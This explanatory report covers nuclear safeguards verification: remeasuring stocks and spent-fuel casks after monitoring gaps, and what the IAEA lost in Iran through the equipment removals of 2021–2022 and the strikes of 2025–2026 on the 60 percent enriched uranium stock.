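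When there are several upper limits on production, the lowest one applies. If the feed allowed 40 kg and the operating time allowed 80 kg, the plant made no more than 40 kg. The lower limit stays at zero until someone finds positive evidence of production, such as a quantity of depleted uranium that only enrichment during the gap could have left behind. Reconstructing a whole programme's past means combining many such limits across many sites.

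### Does a full new inventory cure every gap?

After some gaps, inspectors can make up for the lost monitoring by counting and measuring everything again. Suppose a country has 500 kg of enriched uranium in 20 cylinders, all verified before the gap, and has no means of making or importing more. A year later, inspectors measure every cylinder and again find 500 kg. The country had no other uranium to substitute, so this must be the original material, and any amount hidden elsewhere must be within the measurement uncertainty. If they find 480 kg instead, then 20 kg has left the stock, give or take 3.5 kg, whether the gap lasted one month or ten years.

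Remeasurement works here because nobody could add to the stock and inspectors knew the total beforehand. If the plant from the earlier example were also producing material, finding 480 kg in the store would not rule out 140 kg elsewhere. Without a known total, inspectors could measure all the material presented to them but could not tell whether any was missing.

Inspectors can inventory every place they know about and can enter. To call the result a full inventory of the country, they would already have to know that there is no material anywhere else, and a gap in monitoring production puts that in doubt.

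Even a successful inventory may not reveal how the state used the material during the gap. If all 500 kg is back in its cylinders, the state has kept none of it, but it may have used some of the uranium in the meantime to practise chemical processing. A new inventory is still worth taking in every case, because it removes the doubt about the material in the store and gives inspectors a new baseline.

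### Spent fuel that nobody can easily remeasure

Taking a new inventory of spent fuel in closed dry casks after a monitoring gap is difficult, although this fuel ought to be a good candidate for one. Nobody can produce fuel inside a cask, and the loading record gives the number of assemblies, the long bundles of fuel rods that operators move as single items.

After spent fuel has cooled in a pool for several years, operators typically load 20 to 30 assemblies into a cask, a thick steel or concrete cylinder about 5 metres high. The cask then often stands outdoors for decades, with seals on its lid. Each cask contains several significant quantities of plutonium, which forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. According to Argonne, plutonium in reactor cores and spent fuel made up over 75 percent of the significant quantities of all safeguarded material in 2011, and the timeliness goal for it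 is three months.

If the seal on a spent fuel cask corrodes or breaks, the established remedy is to take the cask back to a pool and open it under water. That is expensive and disrupts the plant, and *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, also describes it as high-risk. Measuring from outside is difficult because the cask is designed to keep radiation in. The outer assemblies also absorb much of the radiation from those in the centre, so a missing assembly would be hardest to notice there. In its research plan, the IAEA (2018) listed a need for better ways to verify and maintain knowledge of spent fuel in such containers.

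#### Gamma rays

Inspectors could not tell from the seals on four casks at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium whether anyone had opened them, and the IAEA asked for help in restoring continuity of knowledge. *Summary Report* (Wharton, Seabury and colleagues, 2013) describes how a team from Idaho National Laboratory tried to do so with a gamma-ray scanner on top of the cask.

The scanner moves a detector inside a 226 kg tungsten shield from one fuel position to the next, so that it mainly picks up gamma rays from the position directly below. Gamma rays that come straight from the fuel keep their characteristic energy, while those that scatter off other atoms lose some. A high share of unscattered rays therefore suggests that the position is full. Few unscattered rays reach the detector, however, because only roughly one gamma ray in 100,000 gets through a cask, and only one in 300 of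 those is unscattered.

The scanner had distinguished full positions from empty ones on a cask in Idaho. The casks at Doel had an additional 18 cm steel shield to protect them against aircraft crashes. The team calculated that the extra steel would cut the signal by a factor of about 26, but that the fuel was younger and about ten times as radioactive in the relevant isotope, so the detector should still record 38 percent of the Idaho count rate. The team first tested the scanner on a cask with known contents. After 15 hours above the cask, it had detected none of the characteristic energies, although a one-hour measurement at the side showed them clearly. The team stopped there and did not check the four casks whose record had lapsed.

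#### Neutrons

Neutrons penetrate steel better than gamma rays do, but most of those that reach the outside have scattered many times and carry little information about where they came from. Ham, Sitaraman and Kerr proposed counting only the fast neutrons, which have scattered less, in *Verification of spent fuel inside dry storage casks using fast neutrons* (2019). In a simulation of a widely used type of cask with 21 fuel assemblies, they replaced the central assembly with a steel dummy. Directly above the dummy, the total number of neutrons fell by only 3.9 percent, while the number with energies between 2 and 5 million electronvolts fell by 36 percent.

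A drop of that size would stand out on a map of the lid, so inspectors would not need an earlier measurement of the same cask for comparison. But in the simulation, only about one in 4,000 of the neutrons reaching the detector above the centre was in the useful energy band. The later laboratory test used a small californium source instead of spent fuel, so it showed that the detector could locate a neutron source but not that the method works on a loaded cask. Most of the neutrons from spent fuel come from curium-244, which has a half-life of 18 years, so about 15 percent of it would be left after 50 years of storage.

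Neutron detectors can also monitor a cask over time. *Neutron Measurements and Monte Carlo Simulations of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (King, Marianno and Chirayath, 2023) describes measurements and simulations for a Texas A&M University prototype that monitors dry casks remotely from the outside. A sudden change in the neutron count would be a warning. An instrument first used after a gap would be far less informative, because the inspector would not know the earlier count. A total that is 4 percent low might mean a missing assembly or merely fuel that spent less time in the reactor.

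Inspectors could compare a new reading of a cask with an earlier one, called a fingerprint. Argonne recommends taking fingerprints that stay usable over very long storage and designing future casks with verification in mind. These recommendations come too late for casks already in storage without a fingerprint. Even when a fingerprint exists, inspectors have to correct it for radioactive decay and, if the cask has moved, for different background radiation. They may need the operator's data on the fuel to make these corrections.

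#### Neutrinos and muons

Antineutrinos from the fuel rarely interact with matter, so they pass through any shielding but are also hard to detect. *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (Durham, Poulson and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that the method would need about 10 tonnes of detector and a year of counting. The *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021* (2022) describes a potential use for casks if researchers can overcome the weak signal, but describes the method as unlikely to be worthwhile for underground repositories.

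Muons have given the best results on real casks. These particles form when cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere, and about 10,000 of them cross each square metre of ground every minute. Many have enough energy to pass through a cask. Dense, heavy elements such as uranium deflect them more than steel or concrete does. Detectors on either side of the cask record each muon's path before and after it passes through, and the change in direction gives a rough estimate of how much fuel it met.

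Durham and colleagues tried this in 2016 on a cask in Idaho that held 18 assemblies in 24 positions. In a column where three assemblies were missing, the deflection was seven standard deviations below the value expected for a full cask, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a column with one assembly missing, it was 2.3 standard deviations below, which would justify a longer measurement but is weak evidence of diversion. The team also knew the loading in advance, so the test was not blind.

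The whole measurement took about 90 days, and wind shook the detectors badly enough to spoil the data for one side of the cask. Ham and colleagues regard the time and the difficulty of fitting the equipment between casks as serious obstacles. Durham and colleagues reply in effect that casks stand untouched for decades and that 90 days still meets the three-month goal. That is true for one cask, but if monitoring lapsed on four, as at Doel, a single set of detectors would need a year. The team expects a purpose-built instrument to be about four times as fast.

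Simulations have given more promising results. *Fast verification of spent nuclear fuel dry casks using cosmic ray muons* (2021) found that a system could determine in about an hour whether at least one assembly is missing, if it didn't have to produce a detailed image. That figure isn't a sound basis for planning inspections until it has been tested on a real cask, because the calculation for Doel was far from the outcome.

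A European project called MUTOMCA has since tested detection of a concealment that is harder to spot, the replacement of fuel with dummies. In 2023 it measured two casks at a storage site run by the company BGZ in Grafenrheinfeld, Germany. One contained only spent fuel and the other a mixture of fuel and dummy elements. *Results on re-verification tests of spent fuel casks with muon tomography* (Bonomi, 2025) describes the work as the first muon reconstruction from real data at an interim storage facility.

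The newest study, *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto, Aymanns and colleagues, 2026), reports that images based on how many muons the cask absorbed distinguished fuel from dummies. Images based on muon deflection were much worse with real data than in simulation. The two detectors could catch muons from only a limited set of directions, even after the team moved them to three positions around the cask.

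All these tests checked for whole assemblies. Someone could also remove individual rods from an assembly, so a complete inspection would have to resolve single rods. Pérez Prada (2026) examined whether that is feasible by simulating 75 hours of muon measurements on a cask with a tenth of its rods missing. The best images came from placing detectors above, below and beside the cask. At a storage site, an operator would have to lift a cask weighing many tonnes to put a detector underneath.

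## What did Iran's removal of monitoring equipment in 2021 and 2022 erase?

Inspectors do not know how many centrifuges Iran has built since February 2021 or where all of them are, and the IAEA has concluded that it cannot restore that knowledge. A cask of spent fuel, by contrast, stays where it is, and its loading record gives the number of assemblies inside. Inspectors kept measuring Iran's declared uranium for four years after February 2021 because a different agreement covered that work.

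### Two agreements

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, centres on nuclear material. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran reached in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It also let inspectors monitor activities and materials that the safeguards agreement hardly covers. These included the production of centrifuge rotor tubes (the thin-walled cylinders that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a tube). They also included heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, and uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore and conversion plants turn into UF6. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally.

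The last full account of all this is the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), dated 23 February, one of a series of reports the agency sends to its 35-nation Board of Governors every few months under the same title. Iran's stock of heavy water had risen by 3.4 tonnes since the previous quarterly report, to 131.4 tonnes, and inspectors could explain the whole change. Iran had produced 7.0 tonnes and purified another 4.0 tonnes of contaminated heavy water, and had shipped 5.4 tonnes abroad and used 2.2 tonnes in research. Inspectors also knew that Iran had taken 97 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, out of storage to replace failed ones. They were continuously monitoring every declared rotor tube and bellows.

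Even then, inspectors could not use the supply of raw material to check how many rotor tubes Iran had made, because Iran was making them from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not kept under continuous containment and surveillance.

### Recordings that inspectors could not see

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step, citing rights under the agreement. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to restrict inspections if the United States did not lift its sanctions, as HSToday, an American security news site, reported. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. These included the Additional Protocol and the special monitoring of enrichment, ore concentrate and centrifuge parts.

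The IAEA objected on legal grounds to the suspension of one item, a rule called modified Code 3.1, which obliges Iran to provide design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had accepted that rule under its ordinary safeguards agreement, which has no procedure for suspending it. On the other items, the agency warned of practical consequences, saying it might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later.

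On 21 February Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, agreed on a temporary arrangement for up to three months. The agency's equipment would keep running, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. The agency called this a "black-box-type system" (Murphy, 2021, *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*). The two sides kept secret the annex listing the monitored activities, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The IAEA hoped to use the recordings to fill in the missing months if Iran returned to the JCPOA.

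The arrangement soon became unclear. On 24 May Grossi and Salehi agreed that the equipment would run, and Iran would keep the data, for one more month. Grossi said that monitoring would continue unchanged until 24 June, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021). On 28 May, however, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding and would only refrain from erasing the recordings for up to a month. It did not answer when the IAEA asked what would happen after 24 June. In September 2021 the IAEA reported that it had only informal indications that its equipment was still running.

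### The attack at Karaj

On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel and removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The inspectors sealed the storage media from three cameras without examining them, but the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. Grossi doubted that the storage medium had simply vanished, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

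Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, said the cameras were unnecessary because other parties to the JCPOA were not complying with it (Karimi and Debre, 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*). Iran also alleged, without offering evidence, that someone had used the IAEA's cameras to plan the attack. The agency denied the claim (Gambrell, 2021, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*). The IAEA had been unable to see the cameras' recordings since February, although it had seen earlier ones.

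Meanwhile, the equipment at other sites was overdue for maintenance. The IAEA normally services devices that do not regularly send data to Vienna at least every three months, and that limit passed around 24 August. On 12 September Grossi and Eslami agreed that inspectors could service the devices and change the storage media, which would remain in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals. Inspectors did this on 20–22 September, about four weeks late. They would have to read the data to establish whether every device had kept recording until then.

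Iran excluded Karaj from the servicing. On 26 September it turned inspectors away from the workshop, so they could neither install cameras nor confirm that production had not resumed. The IAEA said this was contrary to the agreement of 12 September. Nuclear Engineering International reported Iran's position that its own authorities first had to complete technical and security inspections. The IAEA said that under a compromise of 15 December, Iranian security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera in the presence of inspectors. The workshop had been without cameras for about six months when new ones were installed later that month.

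In January 2022 Iran moved the production equipment to Isfahan. It notified the IAEA on 19 January and let the agency install cameras there five days later, according to *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2022). But Iran withheld the recordings, so inspectors could not tell whether production had started, The Jerusalem Post reported.

At Natanz, inspectors had sealed machines for making centrifuge parts and could confirm from the intact seals that the machines were not operating. On 12 April 2022 they installed cameras at Iran's request and then removed the seals, according to the IAEA (2022). From then on, they could not tell whether the machines were running, because the evidence was in camera recordings that Iran held and they could not see.

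### The removal in June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the Board of Governors passed a resolution criticising Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Thirty members voted for it and only Russia and China voted against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the IAEA that any monitoring equipment not required by its ordinary safeguards agreement would have to be removed.

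Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution "hasty and unbalanced" and said it relied on fake information from Israel. A spokesman for the atomic energy organisation described the measures Iran was ending as voluntary signs of goodwill, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA said it had been seeking explanations for the particles since 2019 and, without credible ones, could not confirm that Iran's declarations were complete. The questions about the particles arose under Iran's ordinary safeguards obligations, so removing the JCPOA equipment could not settle them.

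Between 9 and 11 June, IAEA inspectors took down 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant and a flow monitor at the heavy water plant at Khondab. They left the equipment in storage at each site under IAEA seals, the agency reported that September. About 40 cameras installed under the ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

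Until 11 June, the cameras had mostly kept a record that was withheld from inspectors but that they might one day see. After that date, there were no new recordings of centrifuge production, heavy water or ore concentrate.

### What came back in 2023

In March 2023 Iran agreed to allow some further monitoring voluntarily. *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Grossi described the return of the equipment as a "deescalation". On 2 and 3 May inspectors installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. An Iranian spokesman said there were ten, according to Iran International's *Iran Says 10 IAEA Cameras Reinstalled In Esfahan Nuclear Site*. The agency also installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and at the pilot plant at Natanz, the two places where Iran was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent.

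The new cameras could not show what had happened in the previous 11 months, and Iran withheld their recordings. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran argued that a law passed by its parliament had ended all JCPOA transparency measures and that the March agreement did not cover camera data. Inspectors could not service the cameras until 2 September, a month late. Iran also refused to allow cameras at another location where it made rotor tubes and bellows, so even a full release of the new recordings would have covered only part of its production.

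| Period | Record of rotor tube and bellows production |
|---|---|
| Until 23 February 2021 | Continuous monitoring, with data available to inspectors |
| 23 February 2021 to 8 June 2022 | Recordings under seal in Iran, with about six months missing at Karaj |
| Mid-June 2022 to 2 May 2023 | No recordings |
| From May 2023 | Recordings at Isfahan, withheld from inspectors; no cameras at another known location |

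### What inspectors could still verify

In September 2025 the IAEA listed when it had last verified each part of the JCPOA. The dates fall into two groups more than four years apart.

| Subject | Most recent verification |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at the Natanz pilot plant | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at the main Natanz plant | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
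| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

Inspectors lost access to the online enrichment monitor's data in February 2021. The June 2022 date in the list is when the device stopped running.

Inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants until the strikes of June 2025, although they could no longer demand entry on any given day. They also lost some precision because they could not verify uranium still inside the centrifuges and pipes, and had to use Iran's estimates of it until the operator withdrew the product. For example, the IAEA noted that Iran estimated the Natanz pilot plant had produced 16.6 kg of UF6 enriched to 60 percent in the three months to 12 May 2023, and inspectors later verified 17.8 kg.

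Ordinary inspections could also catch undeclared changes. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found that Iran had connected two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in a way substantially different from its declaration. They also found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent. The IAEA reported that it increased its inspections, accepted Iran's explanation of the particles and found no sign in that spring's inventory that Iran had diverted declared material. Inspectors therefore still had knowledge of the uranium in declared plants after Iran removed the JCPOA equipment.

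### Ore concentrate and heavy water

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement requires full accounting of uranium only once it is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, and ore concentrate is not that pure. Since February 2021, Iran has not told the IAEA how much concentrate it has produced or whether it has obtained any elsewhere. Inspectors also lost the means to check that all the concentrate went to the declared conversion plant.

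Without a reliable figure for ore concentrate, inspectors cannot be sure they know Iran's whole supply of natural uranium. This makes it harder to use that supply to calculate the most uranium Iran could have enriched.

For heavy water, one can at least estimate a maximum. Iran declared in 2017 that its plant could produce no more than 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, the plant could have added about 87 tonnes to the verified 131.4 tonnes before the strikes of June 2025. After the strikes, the IAEA judged from satellite images that the plant was no longer operating. The true maximum may be higher, because the 7.0 tonnes that Iran made between the quarterly reports of November 2020 and February 2021 imply a rate above 20 tonnes a year. Inspectors also do not know how much heavy water Iran used or exported, so the estimate is of little use for determining the present stock.

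### Why centrifuges are the hardest to trace

Enriching uranium uses up feed and leaves depleted uranium behind, so a false account of one quantity may conflict with the others. But a workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes handles no nuclear material, so its output never enters the accounts that the ordinary safeguards agreement requires. Neither a radiation monitor at the gate nor dust samples from the storeroom would reveal a new centrifuge.

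Inspectors could in principle draw up a balance for the machines themselves:

held elsewhere = opening stock + production − installed − in declared storage − failed and scrapped

Inspectors had a good figure for Iran's declared opening stock of centrifuges in February 2021 and could count those installed at declared plants. The other figures needed to account for the centrifuges depended on monitoring that Iran had stopped. The number of failed centrifuges alone leaves considerable room for error, since Iran had needed 97 replacements in about three months at one plant. If Iran diverted a working centrifuge and reported it as scrapped, inspectors would have no record to challenge the report with.

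Centrifuges and the equipment to make them are also easy to move, as the transfer from Karaj to Isfahan showed. In September 2021, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) warned that inspectors were losing the ability to detect diversion to undeclared facilities. Grossi raised the same possibility in June 2022, saying that without the cameras the whereabouts of new centrifuges would be "anybody's guess", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

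### How many could Iran have made unseen?

The IAEA's warnings do not include a number. In May 2023 it said only that it could not exclude production "significantly higher" than it had previously observed at declared locations. For comparison, the declared enrichment plants were known to hold more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades just before the strikes of June 2025.

The rate at which Iran installed centrifuges gives a rough idea of how many it could produce. Its plants held 77 such cascades in November 2023, according to IAEA figures, so it had added 48 in about 19 months. At roughly 170 machines each, that is about 8,000 centrifuges, or some 420 a month. If Iran was already producing at this rate during the 11 months without cameras and diverted a tenth of its output, it would have set aside about 460 machines, enough for nearly three cascades.

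This illustrates scale and is not evidence that Iran diverted anything. Production may have been slower if some of the 8,000 machines came from older stocks, or faster if Iran made more machines than it installed.

Even a few cascades could matter. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon in 12 days with three or four advanced cascades. Four cascades contain about 680 centrifuges, roughly 3 percent of the number Iran had installed in June 2025.

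The 12-day estimate assumes that Iran starts with uranium already enriched to 60 percent. Until June 2025, inspectors regularly measured Iran's declared stock of that material, so diverting it to a hidden plant would have carried a high risk of detection. Using undeclared uranium instead would have taken far more enrichment work. Ordinary inspections therefore limited the danger from unknown centrifuges, but that protection ended when inspectors also lost track of the 60 percent uranium.

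### Would the stored recordings have closed the gap?

In February 2021, the IAEA expected the temporary arrangement to let it resume full verification if Iran returned to the JCPOA. But by September, it reported that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined" since the servicing deadline in August.

On 9 June 2022, as the removal began, the IAEA said the loss of data at Karaj had already made it impossible to recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor tube and bellows production. It still thought the recordings could help it judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent with other information, but only if its equipment was back within three to four weeks. Grossi called the chance of reconstructing the record "very, very small", according to World Nuclear News.

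Checking a declaration against recordings is a weaker test than maintaining continuity of knowledge. If Iran declared 5,000 rotor tubes and the recordings showed enough work to make 8,000, inspectors would know something was wrong. If the recordings showed enough work to make 5,000, the declaration would pass, but Iran could have made more tubes where no camera was running.

Three months after the removal, the agency said it would need additional inspections, all of Iran's related records and confirmation that the recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in checking Iran's declared inventory of centrifuges and heavy water. In May 2023 it said it would not be able to re-establish continuity of knowledge and would need a new baseline. The September 2025 report repeated that the loss was permanent for centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water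 and ore concentrate.

The later statements are better supported, because no recordings exist for the 11 months after the removal. For heavy water and ore concentrate, there are no recordings after June 2022. The stored data would still have been useful if Iran had handed it over. Inspectors could have used it to establish much of what Iran produced in the 15 months after February 2021, and then used that production rate to judge Iran's claims about later periods.

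Some of those recordings may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors left the data from the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops at Isfahan in storage at those sites. Three years later, strikes hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. As of September 2025, the IAEA had not been able to return to either place to check whether the recordings had survived.

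## What is known about Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium since the 2025 strikes?

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors have not checked any of it since. They had kept measuring this stock after Iran removed the JCPOA monitoring equipment, so their record of it was intact until the strikes.

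### The last good record

In the 17 days before the strikes, inspectors visited all three of Iran's working enrichment plants: the main plant at Natanz on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. Iran was making 60 percent material at Fordow and the pilot plant. At Isfahan, inspectors visited a uranium conversion plant on 21 May and a fuel plate plant on 9 June.

From these checks, Iran's own figures and the plants' past output, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. Of this, 834.4 kg was in fuel and other forms, and 9,040.5 kg was UF6:

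| Enrichment of the UF6 | Uranium | Change since 17 May | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | +169.7 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | +515.6 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | −90.4 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | +32.3 kg | 265 kg |

The 60 percent stock contained about 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 kg × 0.6), or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The stock enriched up to 5 percent contained even more uranium-235 but amounted to only about four significant quantities, because the threshold for low enriched uranium is 75 kg.

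The 60 percent stock weighed only about 650 kg as UF6, not counting the cylinders, so a few lorries could probably have carried all of it.

The IAEA noted in November 2025 that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg contained about 4.8 kg of uranium-235, or a fifth of a significant quantity. It may have been the newest material. Iran's stock had grown by about 1.2 kg a day since 17 May, so 8 kg is about a week's growth, and inspectors could not verify uranium that was still inside the centrifuges and pipes. Even if none of the 8 kg existed, the total would fall by less than 2 percent.

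On 12 June, the day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to replace older centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow with advanced IR-6 machines. It also planned to enrich uranium to 20 percent in a part of the plant that had enriched it only up to 5 percent. The agency asked for details so that it could put safeguards in place before the changes.

### Why 440.9 kg is not a present stock

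The estimate describes Iran's stock just before the attack. The IAEA gave the same figure, to the first decimal place, in its reports of September and November 2025 and of February and June 2026. The figure stayed the same because the agency had received no new information with which to update it. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, the agency wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

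The true figure for 60 percent material could now be lower if the strikes destroyed cylinders or if Iran further enriched or diluted some of it, and higher if Iran produced more. Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If enrichment did stop and has not resumed, the stock cannot have grown, but inspectors have been unable to confirm this at any enrichment plant.

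Inspectors verified at some point before the strikes that 432.9 kg was present. That measurement would still hold for any cylinder whose seal and walls are still intact, but nobody has been able to examine the cylinders.

### From the first strikes to the Cairo agreement

On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Araghchi's phrase could equally refer to moving cylinders, blocking a tunnel or reinforcing a store. Iran has not declared a transfer, but this is weak evidence that the uranium stayed where it was, because Iran has sent no reports about the material at the bombed sites.

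Inspections stopped at once, with Iran's agreement. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

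Under the one-month timeliness goal, inspectors should have checked the highly enriched uranium again by about the middle of July. On 30 July the IAEA reminded Iran that this verification was overdue. According to the IAEA, Iran proposed a "new Arrangement" in mid-August, under which it would consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would submit a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate cooperation. The proposal therefore set no date for inspectors to see the uranium. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement, and asked for special reports on Iran's highly enriched and low enriched uranium.

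A smaller dispute over documents added to the mistrust. After an inspection at Fordow in May, two inspectors took pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna. The IAEA called this an oversight and returned the pages within two weeks. In August Iran said the two had breached the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of them as inspectors. The agency called that unjustified, saying the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security.

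On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, covering all of Iran's declared facilities and nuclear material. Inspectors would give advance notice of visits to undamaged sites, and Iran would report on the bombed sites and their material "at the earliest possible time". The agreement therefore required Iran to account for the 60 percent uranium but set no fixed deadline.

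Iran carried out only part of the Cairo agreement. In the two days after the signing, the IAEA announced inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan, but at first Iran allowed inspectors into only the Tehran Research Reactor. More visits followed in October and November. Iran never submitted the report on the bombed sites. On 20 November the Board of Governors adopted a resolution asking Grossi for regular reports on the stockpile, including its locations, quantities and chemical forms. Iran told him the same day that it considered the agreement terminated.

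### Access that missed the uranium

Inspections nevertheless continued for another three months. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA considers that the June 2025 attacks hit seven facilities containing nuclear material and an unfinished reactor at Khondab, and left 13 others unaffected. The last is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran says was also attacked. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited all the unaffected facilities except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material, but none of the other nine.

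Inspectors learned little from these visits about the 60 percent uranium, which Iran had kept elsewhere. If they had full access to a laboratory in Tehran, for example, they could confirm that it held no cylinders that day, but Iran had many other places to store them.

Iran cited security as its reason for refusing the rest. On 2 February 2026 it wrote to the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

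On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Satellite images soon showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. At Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, the agency saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, but not to any other site. In February the IAEA wrote that it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it dropped that qualifier because it had also lost access to most of the sites that the bombing had spared.

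### The position in late 2026

A year after the first strikes, Grossi said that a deal gave inspectors access, as Kelly reported, but by November no visit to a bombed site had followed. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out inspections of damaged facilities until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In October Grossi asked for immediate access at a UN Security Council meeting, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

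The IAEA's latest report (13 November 2026) is confidential, but journalists have seen it. The agency called its lack of information about the enriched uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections of the key sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

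At the Board's meeting the following week, Grossi said that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) also reported that Tehran had still not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. By then, inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material that they aim to check every month. The conversion time is one to three weeks, so Iran had ample time to process the uranium, but this alone is not evidence that it did.

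The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no current technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

As Iran says, military attacks stopped inspections twice, in June 2025 and February 2026. But the attacks do not explain why Iran refused inspectors access to the bombed sites in the months between, when it was letting them into undamaged ones. During those months it also refused to supply a written report on the uranium, which would not have required anyone to enter a damaged building.

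### What satellite images can show

Without access, the IAEA has relied largely on commercial satellite images. Iran cannot switch off the satellites or withhold their pictures, as it can with the agency's own cameras. The images can show whether a roof has collapsed or someone has cleared rubble, and roughly when. The agency concluded from images and other open sources that the 2025 strikes destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant and probably did very significant damage at Fordow. It also found no sign of an attack on the Tehran Research Reactor.

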